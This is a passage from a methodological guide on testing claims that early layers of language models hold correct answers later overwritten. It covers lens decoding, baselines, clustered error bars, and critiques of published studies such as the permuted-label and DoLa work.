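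The tester should use the separate questions to make every other choice too. Two lenses, three prompt wordings and 32 layers make 192 comparisons, and limiting the range of layers reduces that number. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) lets its 32-layer models stop only from layer 16 onwards, because earlier layers were often overconfident in wrong answers. The paper describes the halfway point as an empirical choice, so a tester who sets a similar limit should choose it before seeing the test results.

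Large effects remain significant after any such correction. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) compared two sets of prompts in the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B and found that their logit lens results separated at layer 3, with a corrected p-value of 4.7 × 10⁻²⁴. But a small p-value doesn't show what caused the effect. Accuracy in the main condition fell from 100% at layer 11 to 0% by layer 14, while accuracy in the control condition fell from about 100% to 49%. About half of the fall therefore occurred without the labels under study.

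### Correct at some layer

The most generous count accepts a correct answer from any layer. If each of $k$ independent guesses is right with probability $p$, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With four options and five random guesses, this is $1-0.75^5$, or 76%. With 32 guesses it is 99.99%.

Researchers use the same formula for pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ sampled answers is correct, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large $k$ rewards flawed reasoning that eventually produces the right answer. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that, as $k$ grows, the score approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving. That paper's alternative metric counts only problems that the model solves with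 at least a set probability. A layerwise version might require the correct answer to rank first in at least 8 of 32 layers. A default answer that ranks first in eight layers would still pass, so this count also needs a baseline.

The any-layer count was used on image-recognition networks before language models. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) added six internal classifiers to such networks. One network was right on 59% of images from 200 classes. Counting an image as correct if any internal classifier or the final one was right raised this to 75%, which means an internal classifier was right on 39% of the images the network got wrong. Six random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one only 3% of the time, but six among ten plausible classes would include it 47% of the time. Much of the gain could therefore come from the classifiers switching between similar-looking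 classes.

Kaya and colleagues present the 75% as an ideal that requires knowing which prediction is correct. When they stopped at the first sufficiently confident classifier instead, the best accuracy was 60.4%, up from 58.6%. The correct internal predictions that the network later replaced with wrong ones had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions.

Neighbouring layers of a language model usually have similar hidden states, so their answers are not independent guesses. In Pythia-12B, Belrose and colleagues found that a tuned lens trained for one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss. Thirty-two layers may therefore provide only a few independent guesses, in which case the formula with $k = 32$ would give an expected count that is far too high.

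The tester can get a better estimate from how the model's top-ranked option changes across layers. For each missed question, the tester lists the options that ranked first at some layer, leaving out the wrong final answer. In an invented example with four options, three remain that could be correct. If one of those three, picked at random, ranked first at an earlier layer, it would have a one in three chance of being correct.

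| Other options that ranked first at some layer | Missed questions | Chance that one is correct | Expected correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 150 | 1/3 | 50 |
| Two | 90 | 2/3 | 60 |
| Three | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 400 | | 170 |

If the correct answer appeared on 190 of the 400 questions, a paper could report that the model had the right answer at some layer for 48% of its errors. Switching alone would account for 170 of them. The excess of 20 has a standard deviation of about 7.3, so there may be a real effect, but it is much smaller than 48% suggests. The calculation assumes that the three remaining options are equally likely to be correct. If they aren't, the tester can use the same restricted shuffle as before and count how often each question's sequence of answers contains its new key.

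*RAEE* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that for an average of 90.66% of the errors made by RoBERTa-large, an older language model, some intermediate layer gave the correct answer. Most of the paper's tasks have only two labels, so any layer that disagrees with a wrong final answer is correct. The figure therefore largely measures how often the preferred label changes between layers.

The method has to choose a layer without knowing the answer, so it looks up similar training examples and stops at a layer that gave the right answer for them. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, accuracy rose from 83.60% to 84.63%. Correcting 90.66% of the errors would have raised it to about 98%. On CR, a set of customer reviews, accuracy fell from 79.55% to 68.05%.

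Accuracy rose a great deal on other tasks. On SUBJ, which separates subjective sentences from objective ones, it rose from 51.45% to 84.05%. But if one layer always answers "subjective" and another always answers "objective", choosing the layer that was right for similar examples amounts to copying their label. Comparing this method with a simple vote among the same examples' labels would show how much of the gain comes from copying.

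### Counting near misses

Some studies count an answer as known if it ranks among the model's top five or ten predictions. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) applies this test to the final output of Llama3-8B. On questions from DBpedia, a database of facts, the correct answer ranked first 17.2% of the time and in the top five 57.9% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign of substantial stored knowledge.

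Common answers pass such a test easily because a layer can rank ten of them near the top on every question, so the baseline has to be equally lenient. In the running example, suppose the ten most common answers are correct for 8%, 6%, 5%, 4%, 4%, 3%, 3%, 3%, 2% and 2% of the missed questions.

| Criterion | Layer 17 | Fixed list of common answers | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 45 | 32 | 13 |
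| Top 5 | 120 | 108 | 12 |
| Top 10 | 172 | 160 | 12 |

Counting an answer as correct when it ranks in the top ten, rather than only when it ranks first, makes the raw count almost four times as large but doesn't increase the excess over the baseline. In multiple-choice tests, checking the top four can be completely uninformative. Gupta and colleagues found that A, B, C and D tend to fill the first four ranks by the middle layers. Once they do, all four options pass on every question, whether right or wrong.

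A stricter criterion compares answers with each other. *Inside-Out* (2025) credits a model with full knowledge of a fact only if it scores correct answers above incorrect ones. This removes the benefit of a long list, although an answer can still score highest because it is popular.

### Flips in both directions

Later layers also correct early mistakes. If layer 17 is right on 45 of the 400 questions that the final layer misses and on 75 of the 600 that it gets right, the later layers replaced 45 correct answers with wrong ones and 525 wrong answers with correct ones.

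Nearer the output, the two counts may be almost equal. Suppose that only layer 30 is right on 45 questions and only the final layer is right on 40. McNemar's test divides the difference between two such counts, $b$ and $c$, by the same standard error as in the embedding-lens example:

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Here $z$ is 5/9.2, or about 0.5. The last layers may only have switched between answers to which the model gave nearly equal probability. Showing that stopping early would improve accuracy requires a clear surplus of early-only successes, while showing that the model overwrote particular facts requires an excess over the baselines instead.

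Flips from wrong to right can be systematic too. *Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) used 278 pairs of prompts that differ only in a word, such as a negation, that reverses the correct answer. Across 17 models, the middle layers tended to lean towards the wrong answer before late layers corrected it, and final accuracy was at least 97%. Counting only lost answers would have missed nearly all of these corrections.

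Deng also used paired t-tests to compare base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same pairs. Tuning increased the lean towards wrong answers in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion or more parameters (t values from 5.4 to 9.7) and decreased it in Llama-3-8B (t = −2.31). The Llama result would be significant by itself, but the table contains nine comparisons, and a Bonferroni correction raises its p-value from about 0.02 to 0.19. The increase in Qwen2.5 is therefore much better established than the decrease in Llama.

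### Intervals by question and by relation

When a layer is compared with a baseline, the result also depends on how many correct answers the two share, so publishing only their totals is not enough. Suppose layer 17 and the constant guess are both right on 24 missed questions, only the layer is right on 21, and only the guess is right on 8. Then $z = 13/\sqrt{29}$, or 2.4. If they had the same totals, 45 and 32, but were never right on the same question, $z$ would be only 1.5.

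Question-level intervals treat each question as independent evidence, so they are too narrow when questions come in groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this for standard tests. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping made the standard error about three times as large. Factual questions form groups by relation, because a default answer tends to help or hurt accuracy across a whole relation.

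For question $i$, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the layer is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ questions in relations $r$, the standard error of the average difference $\bar d$ is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_r\Big(\sum_{i \in r}(d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Suppose the 400 missed questions come from 20 relations with 20 questions each. The layer gains 8 answers over the baseline in one relation and 7 in another. It gains one answer in each of six relations, loses one in each of eight, and ties in the other four, so the net gain is still 13.

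| Unit | Standard error | 95% interval for the excess |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 5.3 | 3 to 23 |
| Relation | 10.9 | −8 to 34 |

The result now looks much weaker, because two relations account for more than the whole excess. It may be real for those two, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of fact.

Different wordings of one question should also stay together in resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases, and cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Resampling whole relations keeps both the questions and their wordings together. The Python library *evalci* (2026) provides paired and clustered comparisons for evaluation results.

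### A compact reporting table

One table can show most of what a reader needs to judge a result. In this invented report, the tester used separate questions to choose layer 18. An answer counts as rare if it is correct for at most 2% of the questions in its relation.

| | All 1,000 questions | 400 questions the final layer misses |
|---|---|---|
| Early-layer accuracy | 26% | 14% |
| Restricted unigram | 5% | 4% |
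| Embedding lens | 7% | 5% |
| Majority answer | 12% | 8% |
| Name-only classifier | 14% | 9% |
| Excess accuracy | 12 points | 5 points |
| 95% interval, by question | 9 to 15 points | 1 to 9 points |
| 95% interval, by relation | 5 to 19 points | −1 to 11 points |
| Input dependence: subject swaps that switch the preferred answer | 38% | 16% |
| Accuracy on rare answers (strongest baseline) | 9% (3%) | 5% (2%) |

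A note under the table should state which lens was used, how many layers were tried, and how many answers flipped in each direction (here, 56 lost and 396 gained). For a multiple-choice test, the label prior and the choices-only score replace the popularity baselines.

The first column is good evidence that layer 18 carries information that the baselines lack. The second column is less convincing because, although its 14% corresponds to 56 apparently overwritten answers, the excess is only 20 and the interval by relation includes zero. If 300 of the missed questions have rare answers, the layer is right on 15 of them and the strongest baseline on 6. Those 15 are the best cases to examine individually, starting with whether the answer changes when the subject or the relation does.

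## Published cases of early answers that beat the final output

Researchers have run some of these checks on their own claims, but rarely all of them. Halawi and colleagues tested models on prompts with wrongly labelled examples and ruled out the simplest kinds of lucky guess. A later claim about counting letters is harder to assess. Work on decoding, model weights and confidence complicates these claims, because early layers can hold plausible wrong answers and late layers can add errors that have little to do with the question.

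### Wrong labels in the prompt

Each prompt in the study contained up to 40 solved examples from one of 14 text classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, inference between sentences, and topic. The labels were either correct or permuted. In the permuted case, all examples of a class received the same wrong label, so every sports article might be marked "Business". Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to decode 11 models of 410 million to 20 billion parameters. They scored them with the median-threshold rule, under which a fixed preference for one label scores no better than chance.

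With 40 examples, permuted labels lowered GPT-J's final accuracy by 28 percentage points. The model was copying the examples rather than making random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the wrong label that the examples implied about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the labels were correct or permuted. In GPT-J, the two accuracies began to separate between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. The researchers then zeroed every layer after a chosen point, which gives the same answers as a logit lens at that point.

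| Model | Permuted labels: full model | Permuted labels: late layers zeroed | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: late layers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (after layer 16) | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT2-XL (after layer 30) | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (after layer 32) | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

With permuted labels, GPT-J gains 10.3 points, GPT2-XL 2.7 and GPT-NeoX 0.9. The reported standard errors are about 1.5 points, so if the two scores for each model are independent, the gains are 5, 1.3 and 0.4 times their standard errors. The reported errors may be too large, because 1.5 points is what one would expect from a single dataset of 1,000 prompts, and each figure is an average over 14 datasets. GPT-J's gain is convincing even with the larger errors, while GPT-NeoX's is small whichever errors are used.

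A model that copies wrong labels can score below chance, so an early layer could beat its final output without having any information about the correct labels. Random guessing would average about 36% across the 14 datasets, based on the usual number of labels in each. GPT-J's final output scores close to that, and its layer 16 scores 11 or 12 points higher, so layer 16 does have information about the correct labels.

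However, the wrong examples also lower accuracy at layer 16, from 64.0% with correct labels to 47.7% with permuted ones. This 16.3-point drop is more than half of the full model's 28-point loss. If the model has already computed the right answer at layer 16, it has done so on far fewer questions than it would with correct examples.

### How stable the result is

Halawi and colleagues found that an intermediate layer beat the full model in all 11 models, but the margin varied. They counted wins on 16 tasks, which were the 14 datasets plus two toy tasks.

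| Model | Layer used | Tasks on which it beat the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 19 | 16 of 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 of 16 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 of 16 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 of 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 of 16 |
| Pythia-410M, 6.9B and 12B | 14, 5 and 16 | 11 of 16 each |

If a layer and the final output were equally good, the layer would win on at least 11 of 16 independent tasks about 10% of the time, and on at least 12 about 4% of the time, so the evidence from any one Pythia model is fairly weak. The chosen layer also changes between results, from 30 to 36 in GPT2-XL and from 32 to 27 in GPT-NeoX. If the researchers picked these layers after seeing the scores, the wins need a correction for choosing the best of many layers. But GPT-J's layer is the same in both results, and Llama2-7B's 16 wins would be hard to get just by picking the best layer.

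Whether accuracy peaks before the final layer also depends on the prompt format. The researchers tested GPT-J with 15 formats on SST-2, a set of film reviews. With permuted labels, accuracy rose and then fell across the layers for ten formats. Four showed no such pattern, and one gave poor results even with correct labels.

The median threshold affects the early scores, but it does not create the advantage over the final output. Without calibration, GPT-J's early-layer accuracies were noisier, but early decoding still beat the full model on most of the datasets. The uncalibrated result is the relevant evidence for claims that stopping early would have given the correct answer.

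When the prompt's examples are correct, zeroing the late layers changes the scores of the three models in the first table by about 1.5 points or less. Halawi and colleagues write that models tend to "overthink" even with correct examples, but these averages give little support for that claim. The gain appears mainly when the prompt contains errors the model can copy.

### Removing the heads that copy

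The best evidence that late layers cause the errors comes from ablation experiments, which don't depend on a lens. When Halawi and colleagues zeroed only the late attention heads in GPT-J, accuracy with permuted labels rose to 47.6%, almost as much as when they removed whole layers. Zeroing only the late MLPs gave 38.0%, hardly better than the full model.

They then looked for the heads responsible for the copying. Such a head should attend to the labels of earlier examples, mainly those whose inputs are in the same class as the new input. In a toy task about plants, sports and animals, a head processing the new input "beet" would attend to the wrong label after "tomato" and "garlic". The researchers scored every head by its attention to the labels of same-class examples minus its average attention to the labels of other examples, and selected the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J.

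Removing these five heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and permuted prompts by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct examples fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads had little effect. The researchers chose the heads using the toy task and tested them on other data, so the improvement can't come from picking heads that happened to suit the test data.

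The heads also push the output toward the wrong label, as expected. On the toy task, they raised the wrong label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. Over 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

These tests explain part of why the final output is wrong. The effect of these heads depends on which examples share a class with the new input, whereas a general shift towards common words would not. The tests provide less evidence about how the rest of the model gets the answer right, since removing the copied labels would help whether the model uses the meaning of the whole review or only reacts to a few words in it.

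### What the labels A and B rule out

Halawi and colleagues also replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in the SST-2 examples. Early decoding scored above chance with the original words and permuted labels, but not with "A" and "B", where it still beat the final output. An early layer can therefore outperform the full model even when its accuracy gives no evidence that it encodes the correct answer.

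A fixed label prior can't explain the success on the original labels, because early decoding beats chance with them under the median rule. A general advantage of the scoring method can't explain it either, because that would also have helped with A and B in the control. The last prompt token can't be the cause, because it is the same for every SST-2 prompt in a given format.

A simple association between words and labels would pass this control. Suppose a layer raises the probability of "Negative" whenever a review contains words such as "awful" or "dreck". It will do well with the original labels even if the examples are wrong, because the model learned the association in pretraining. It has no such association with "B", so its accuracy falls to chance. A layer that properly computes a review's sentiment would show the same pattern if it had not yet linked that sentiment to "A" or "B".

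A hypothetical test shows how to tell them apart. It has 100 reviews with balanced labels. The wording matches the sentiment in 80 of them and suggests the opposite in the other 20, as in "far from awful".

| | 80 ordinary reviews | 20 reversed reviews | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer that associates words with labels | 76 | 2 | 78% |
| Layer that judges the whole review | 62 | 16 | 78% |

Both layers are 28 points above chance, but only the second does well when the wording is misleading. The classification version of an input swap is to edit a review so that its sentiment changes but most of its words stay the same. In Deng's prompt pairs, one word reverses the answer and middle layers lean toward the wrong one, which suggests that many models would look more like the first row.

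Halawi and colleagues do not report a word-based classifier as a baseline or, for the tasks with two sentences, scores with one sentence withheld. Their results support the claim that GPT-J's middle layers carry information about the correct label that late heads override, but don't establish how much of that information goes beyond individual words. A word like "awful" is real evidence about a review, so the early answer isn't just luck. Still, saying that the model "knows the right answer" suggests more than the experiments test.

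### The SICK replication

The logit lens works poorly on BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens. They report results on SICK, one of the 14 datasets, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The possible answers are "True", "False" and "Not sure", so chance is 33%.

In BLOOM-560M, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, accuracy with wrong examples in the prompt peaked at about 40–45% in an early layer, 7 to 12 points above chance, and fell to chance at the final layer. Choosing the highest of many layers inflates the peak a little. If the test used 1,000 prompts, as Halawi and colleagues did, accuracy at an uninformative layer would have a standard error of 1.5 points, and the best of 32 independent uninformative layers would average about 3 points above chance, well below the observed peaks.

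The replication adds a second readout and three models. The tuned lens is trained without correct labels, so it can't have learned SICK's answers in training. The median rule again accounts for fixed label preferences.

It provides less evidence about shallow cues. A layer could beat chance on SICK by detecting that one sentence contains "not" and the other doesn't, or that the sentences share most of their words. The first cue may be available from one sentence alone, which a baseline that withholds the other sentence would reveal. The second requires both sentences but no understanding of how they relate, so testing for it requires a baseline based on word overlap.

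### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reports that models often compute how many times a letter occurs in a word and then suppress the answer. It tests Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on prompts of the form "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is".

The final answers were close to chance. The correct count was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across the 10,000 test prompts, so always guessing one of these counts would score 33%. Qwen2.5-3B output "1" for nearly every prompt, and Llama-3.2-3B's answers were spread almost evenly regardless of the word.

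Because the counts are balanced, always giving a common number can't raise overall accuracy above 33%. But it can score higher on the prompts the model gets wrong. If Qwen outputs "1" every time, all its errors are on prompts where the answer is 2 or 3. An early layer that decodes to "2" on every prompt would be right on half of those errors without counting anything. The baseline for cases where the early layer is right and the final answer is wrong would then be 50%. The study reports the 33% baseline for final answers, but no number-frequency baseline for the early layers.

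Its main evidence for stored counts comes from linear probes. For each letter, the researchers collected up to several thousand words, with 1,000 for each count, and trained a probe to predict the count from the hidden state. At the last token of the word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers. With four possible counts, always guessing the same count would score 25%. The probes also worked on prompts the model answered wrongly.

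The researchers did not train a probe on shuffled counts, arguing that this control is unnecessary because no word appears in both the training and test sets. This prevents the probe from memorising whole words, but different words can share pieces. A probe could learn that words ending in "ness" have at least two s's, or that long words tend to contain more e's. Testing a simple classifier based on word endings and length would show how much of the 80% these cues explain.

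Even a perfect probe would not show that the model had an early answer. The probe reads the count at the word, but the model has to answer at the end of the prompt, where probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was consistently below 80%. A lens is needed there, and the study's lens results measure something other than accuracy. On about 100 wrongly answered prompts for each model, the researchers tracked the gap

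$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

through the layers. It grew towards the end, which they interpret as suppression. In Qwen2.5-3B, they attribute about 4 points of suppression to the second-to-last layer's MLP, 9 to the final layer's attention heads and 8 to its MLP.

This gap can grow without any suppression. Here are invented probabilities for a word with two i's.

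| | "1" (model's answer) | "2" (correct) | Gap | Odds of "1" over "2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 2 to 1 |
| Final layer | 50% | 25% | 25 points | 2 to 1 |

The gap is 250 times as large at the final layer, even though the correct answer has become far more probable and the model's preference for "1" hasn't changed. Selecting wrong answers adds to the problem, because the model's answer is by definition the most probable token at the final layer. The gap therefore can't be negative there, but it can be in earlier layers.

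The difference in logits between "1" and "2" is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how much probability the layer gives to numbers in general. The researchers use a similar measure when they copy activations between prompts to find which components affect the answer. In that experiment, one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B lowered the preference for the correct count by around 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. This is more direct evidence of interference, but it covers only prompts where the model already preferred the correct count.

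The same prompt pairs, which change the word or the letter (for example, replacing "apple", with one a, with "ada", with two), could provide the missing test. If an early layer's top-ranked number changed correctly with the word on prompts where the final output stayed at "1", that would be good evidence of an overwritten count. The published results support the claim that count information is present at the word, but they do not show how often the correct number ranks first in an early layer.

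### Subtracting the early answer

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, treat early predictions as a source of error. Their decoding method favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the final one. For a token $v$, the score is

$$\log \frac{q_N(v)}{q_M(v)}$$

where $q_N$ is the final layer's distribution and $q_M$ is an earlier layer's, both decoded with the model's output matrix. Only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's final probability are eligible. For each new token, the method selects the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final one, within a set range of layers.

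Their illustration asks for the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is probable at every layer, while the correct answer, "Olympia", rises later. With invented numbers:

| | Earlier layer | Final layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" | 40% | 45% | 1.1 |
| "Olympia" | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |

Ordinary decoding gives "Seattle", and the ratio gives "Olympia". Like a blank prompt in the subject-blanking test, the earlier layer estimates which answers the model would assign high probability to before it uses the relevant fact.

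The method goes wrong if the earlier layer already has the right answer. Suppose "Paris" rises from 40% at the earlier layer to 60% at the final layer, and "Lyon" rises from 1% to 8%. "Lyon" is just eligible, and the method picks it because its ratio of 8 beats the 1.5 for "Paris". Whether subtraction helps is therefore some evidence of whether early answers are mostly defaults or mostly correct.

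The results favour subtraction, but the size of the benefit depends on the measure. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and MC1 is the share of these questions on which the model scores the true answer highest. FACTOR tests factuality in longer passages.

| Model | TruthfulQA, MC1 | FACTOR, Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 25.6% → 32.2% | 58.6% → 62.2% |
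| LLaMA-13B | 28.3% → 28.9% | 62.6% → 66.2% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% → 30.5% | 69.5% → 70.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8% → 31.1% | 72.2% → 72.4% |

Only the smallest model gains much on MC1. On MC2, which combines the scores of all the true and false answers, LLaMA-33B rose from 49.5% to 62.3% even though its MC1 score fell. Chuang and colleagues reasonably consider MC1 the less stable measure, but the MC2 gain is weak evidence that early layers contained facts missing from the output, because the model picked the true answer less often.

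The layers involved are also not very early. On TruthfulQA, validation always selected the last range of layers, which was the second half of LLaMA-7B and the last quarter of LLaMA-65B. The LLaMA-7B range includes layer 19, where Halawi and colleagues found better answers than the final output in the similar Llama2-7B.

The two findings are compatible because the prompts differ. When the prompt contains wrongly labelled examples, late layers copy the false labels, so an earlier layer is a safer source for the answer. On ordinary questions, late layers often add the relevant fact, and the earlier layer is a useful estimate of the model's default answer. If this is right, applying DoLa to prompts with permuted labels should make the copying worse, because the false label gains probability in the late layers. When layers disagree, a tester can't assume in advance which one is right.

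### Late layers that add common words

An early layer can also win because a late one adds an irrelevant word. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, found evidence of this by simplifying a model's weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components,

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

where $\sigma_i$ measures the size of each component. Their method, LASER, keeps only the largest components of one matrix and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, with no further training.

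Reducing the rank of a matrix in a single layer of GPT-J raised its accuracy on CounterFact, a set of factual questions with one-token answers, from 13.3% to 24.1%. The gains came from reducing MLP matrices in later layers, while the same reduction in early layers made the model worse.

On the questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after the change, the original model had mostly produced words such as "the" and "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the small components, the model produced either common words or a wrong answer of the right type. Both results complicate the search for overwritten facts. If an early layer gives "French" and the final output is "the", the late layers may have made "the" more likely in general without changing which language ranks highest.

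The tester can check whether a late layer replaced the answer by comparing only the plausible answers at the final layer. For example, if the final probabilities are 12% for "the", 10% for "French" and 4% for "English", the top token is wrong, but "French" is still the most likely language, so the case shouldn't count as an overwritten fact. If "English" is the most likely language, a late layer may have replaced the answer, and the case is worth testing with an input swap.

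Restricting the answers also makes popularity more important. Sharma and colleagues report that most of the gains were on facts that occur less often in GPT-J's training data, and suggest that LASER makes weakly learned facts accessible. This pattern is more consistent with recall than with guessing, but a rare fact can have a common answer. One of their examples is that the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was French. That fact may be rare in the training data, but "French" is a good guess for many people in such a dataset. To separate recall from guessing, one would compare the gain with the majority-answer baseline for each relation and look at rare facts with uncommon answers.

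### Better confidence without a better answer

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the Final Layer* that late-intermediate layers give better confidence estimates than the final layer in languages other than English. They tested eight model families on multiple-choice questions in over 100 languages. The answers never change, so this is not a case of early answers beating the final output.

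The researchers take the option that the final layer chooses and trace its probability back through the layers. They then compare each layer's probability with whether the final answer was right. Their main measure, expected calibration error, sorts the answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

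where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers are in group $b$. For LLaMA3's final layer, the error was 4.6% in English and 23.1% on average in other languages. In many languages the lowest error was at layer 24 or later, out of 32, but before the final layer.

A layer can have a low calibration error without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 18% of questions right, a layer that gives every answer 18% confidence has a calibration error of zero. On a set of maths problems in Bengali, LLaMA3 was right 18% of the time, and one confidence measure had a calibration error of 66.0% at the final layer and 1.6% at layer 23. The lower error alone doesn't show that confidence at layer 23 was higher for correct solutions than for wrong ones.

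The AUC is a better guide. Here it is the probability that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. The table compares the final layer with the best single intermediate layer, which the researchers chose using separate questions.

| Model and test | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, exam questions | 22.4% → 14.3% | 64.1% → 71.4% |
| LLaMA3, reading comprehension | 17.7% → 13.7% | 69.0% → 71.3% |
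| Aya, exam questions | 24.4% → 17.6% | 68.3% → 66.7% |
| Aya, reading comprehension | 15.7% → 15.4% | 72.9% → 66.8% |

In LLaMA3, the intermediate layer's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones better than the final layer's does. In Aya, a multilingual model, the intermediate layer's confidence is closer to the average accuracy but distinguishes right from wrong less well. The researchers also found that calibration improves in the late-intermediate layers of LLaMA-3.1-70B, a much larger model than those in most layerwise studies.

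Zhou and colleagues suggest that the final layer adapts its output towards English, which reduces confidence in other languages. They describe their evidence as consistent with this explanation, but they did not isolate the cause. The main tests also use option letters, so a preference for English words would not directly favour one option over another.

Such a preference could matter more for open questions. If a French prompt asks for a country, an early layer might decode to "Allemagne" and the final layer to "Germany". Under a strict answer key, this would count as a correct answer that the model lost, although only the language changed. A tester working in several languages should therefore accept translations at every layer when counting overwritten answers.
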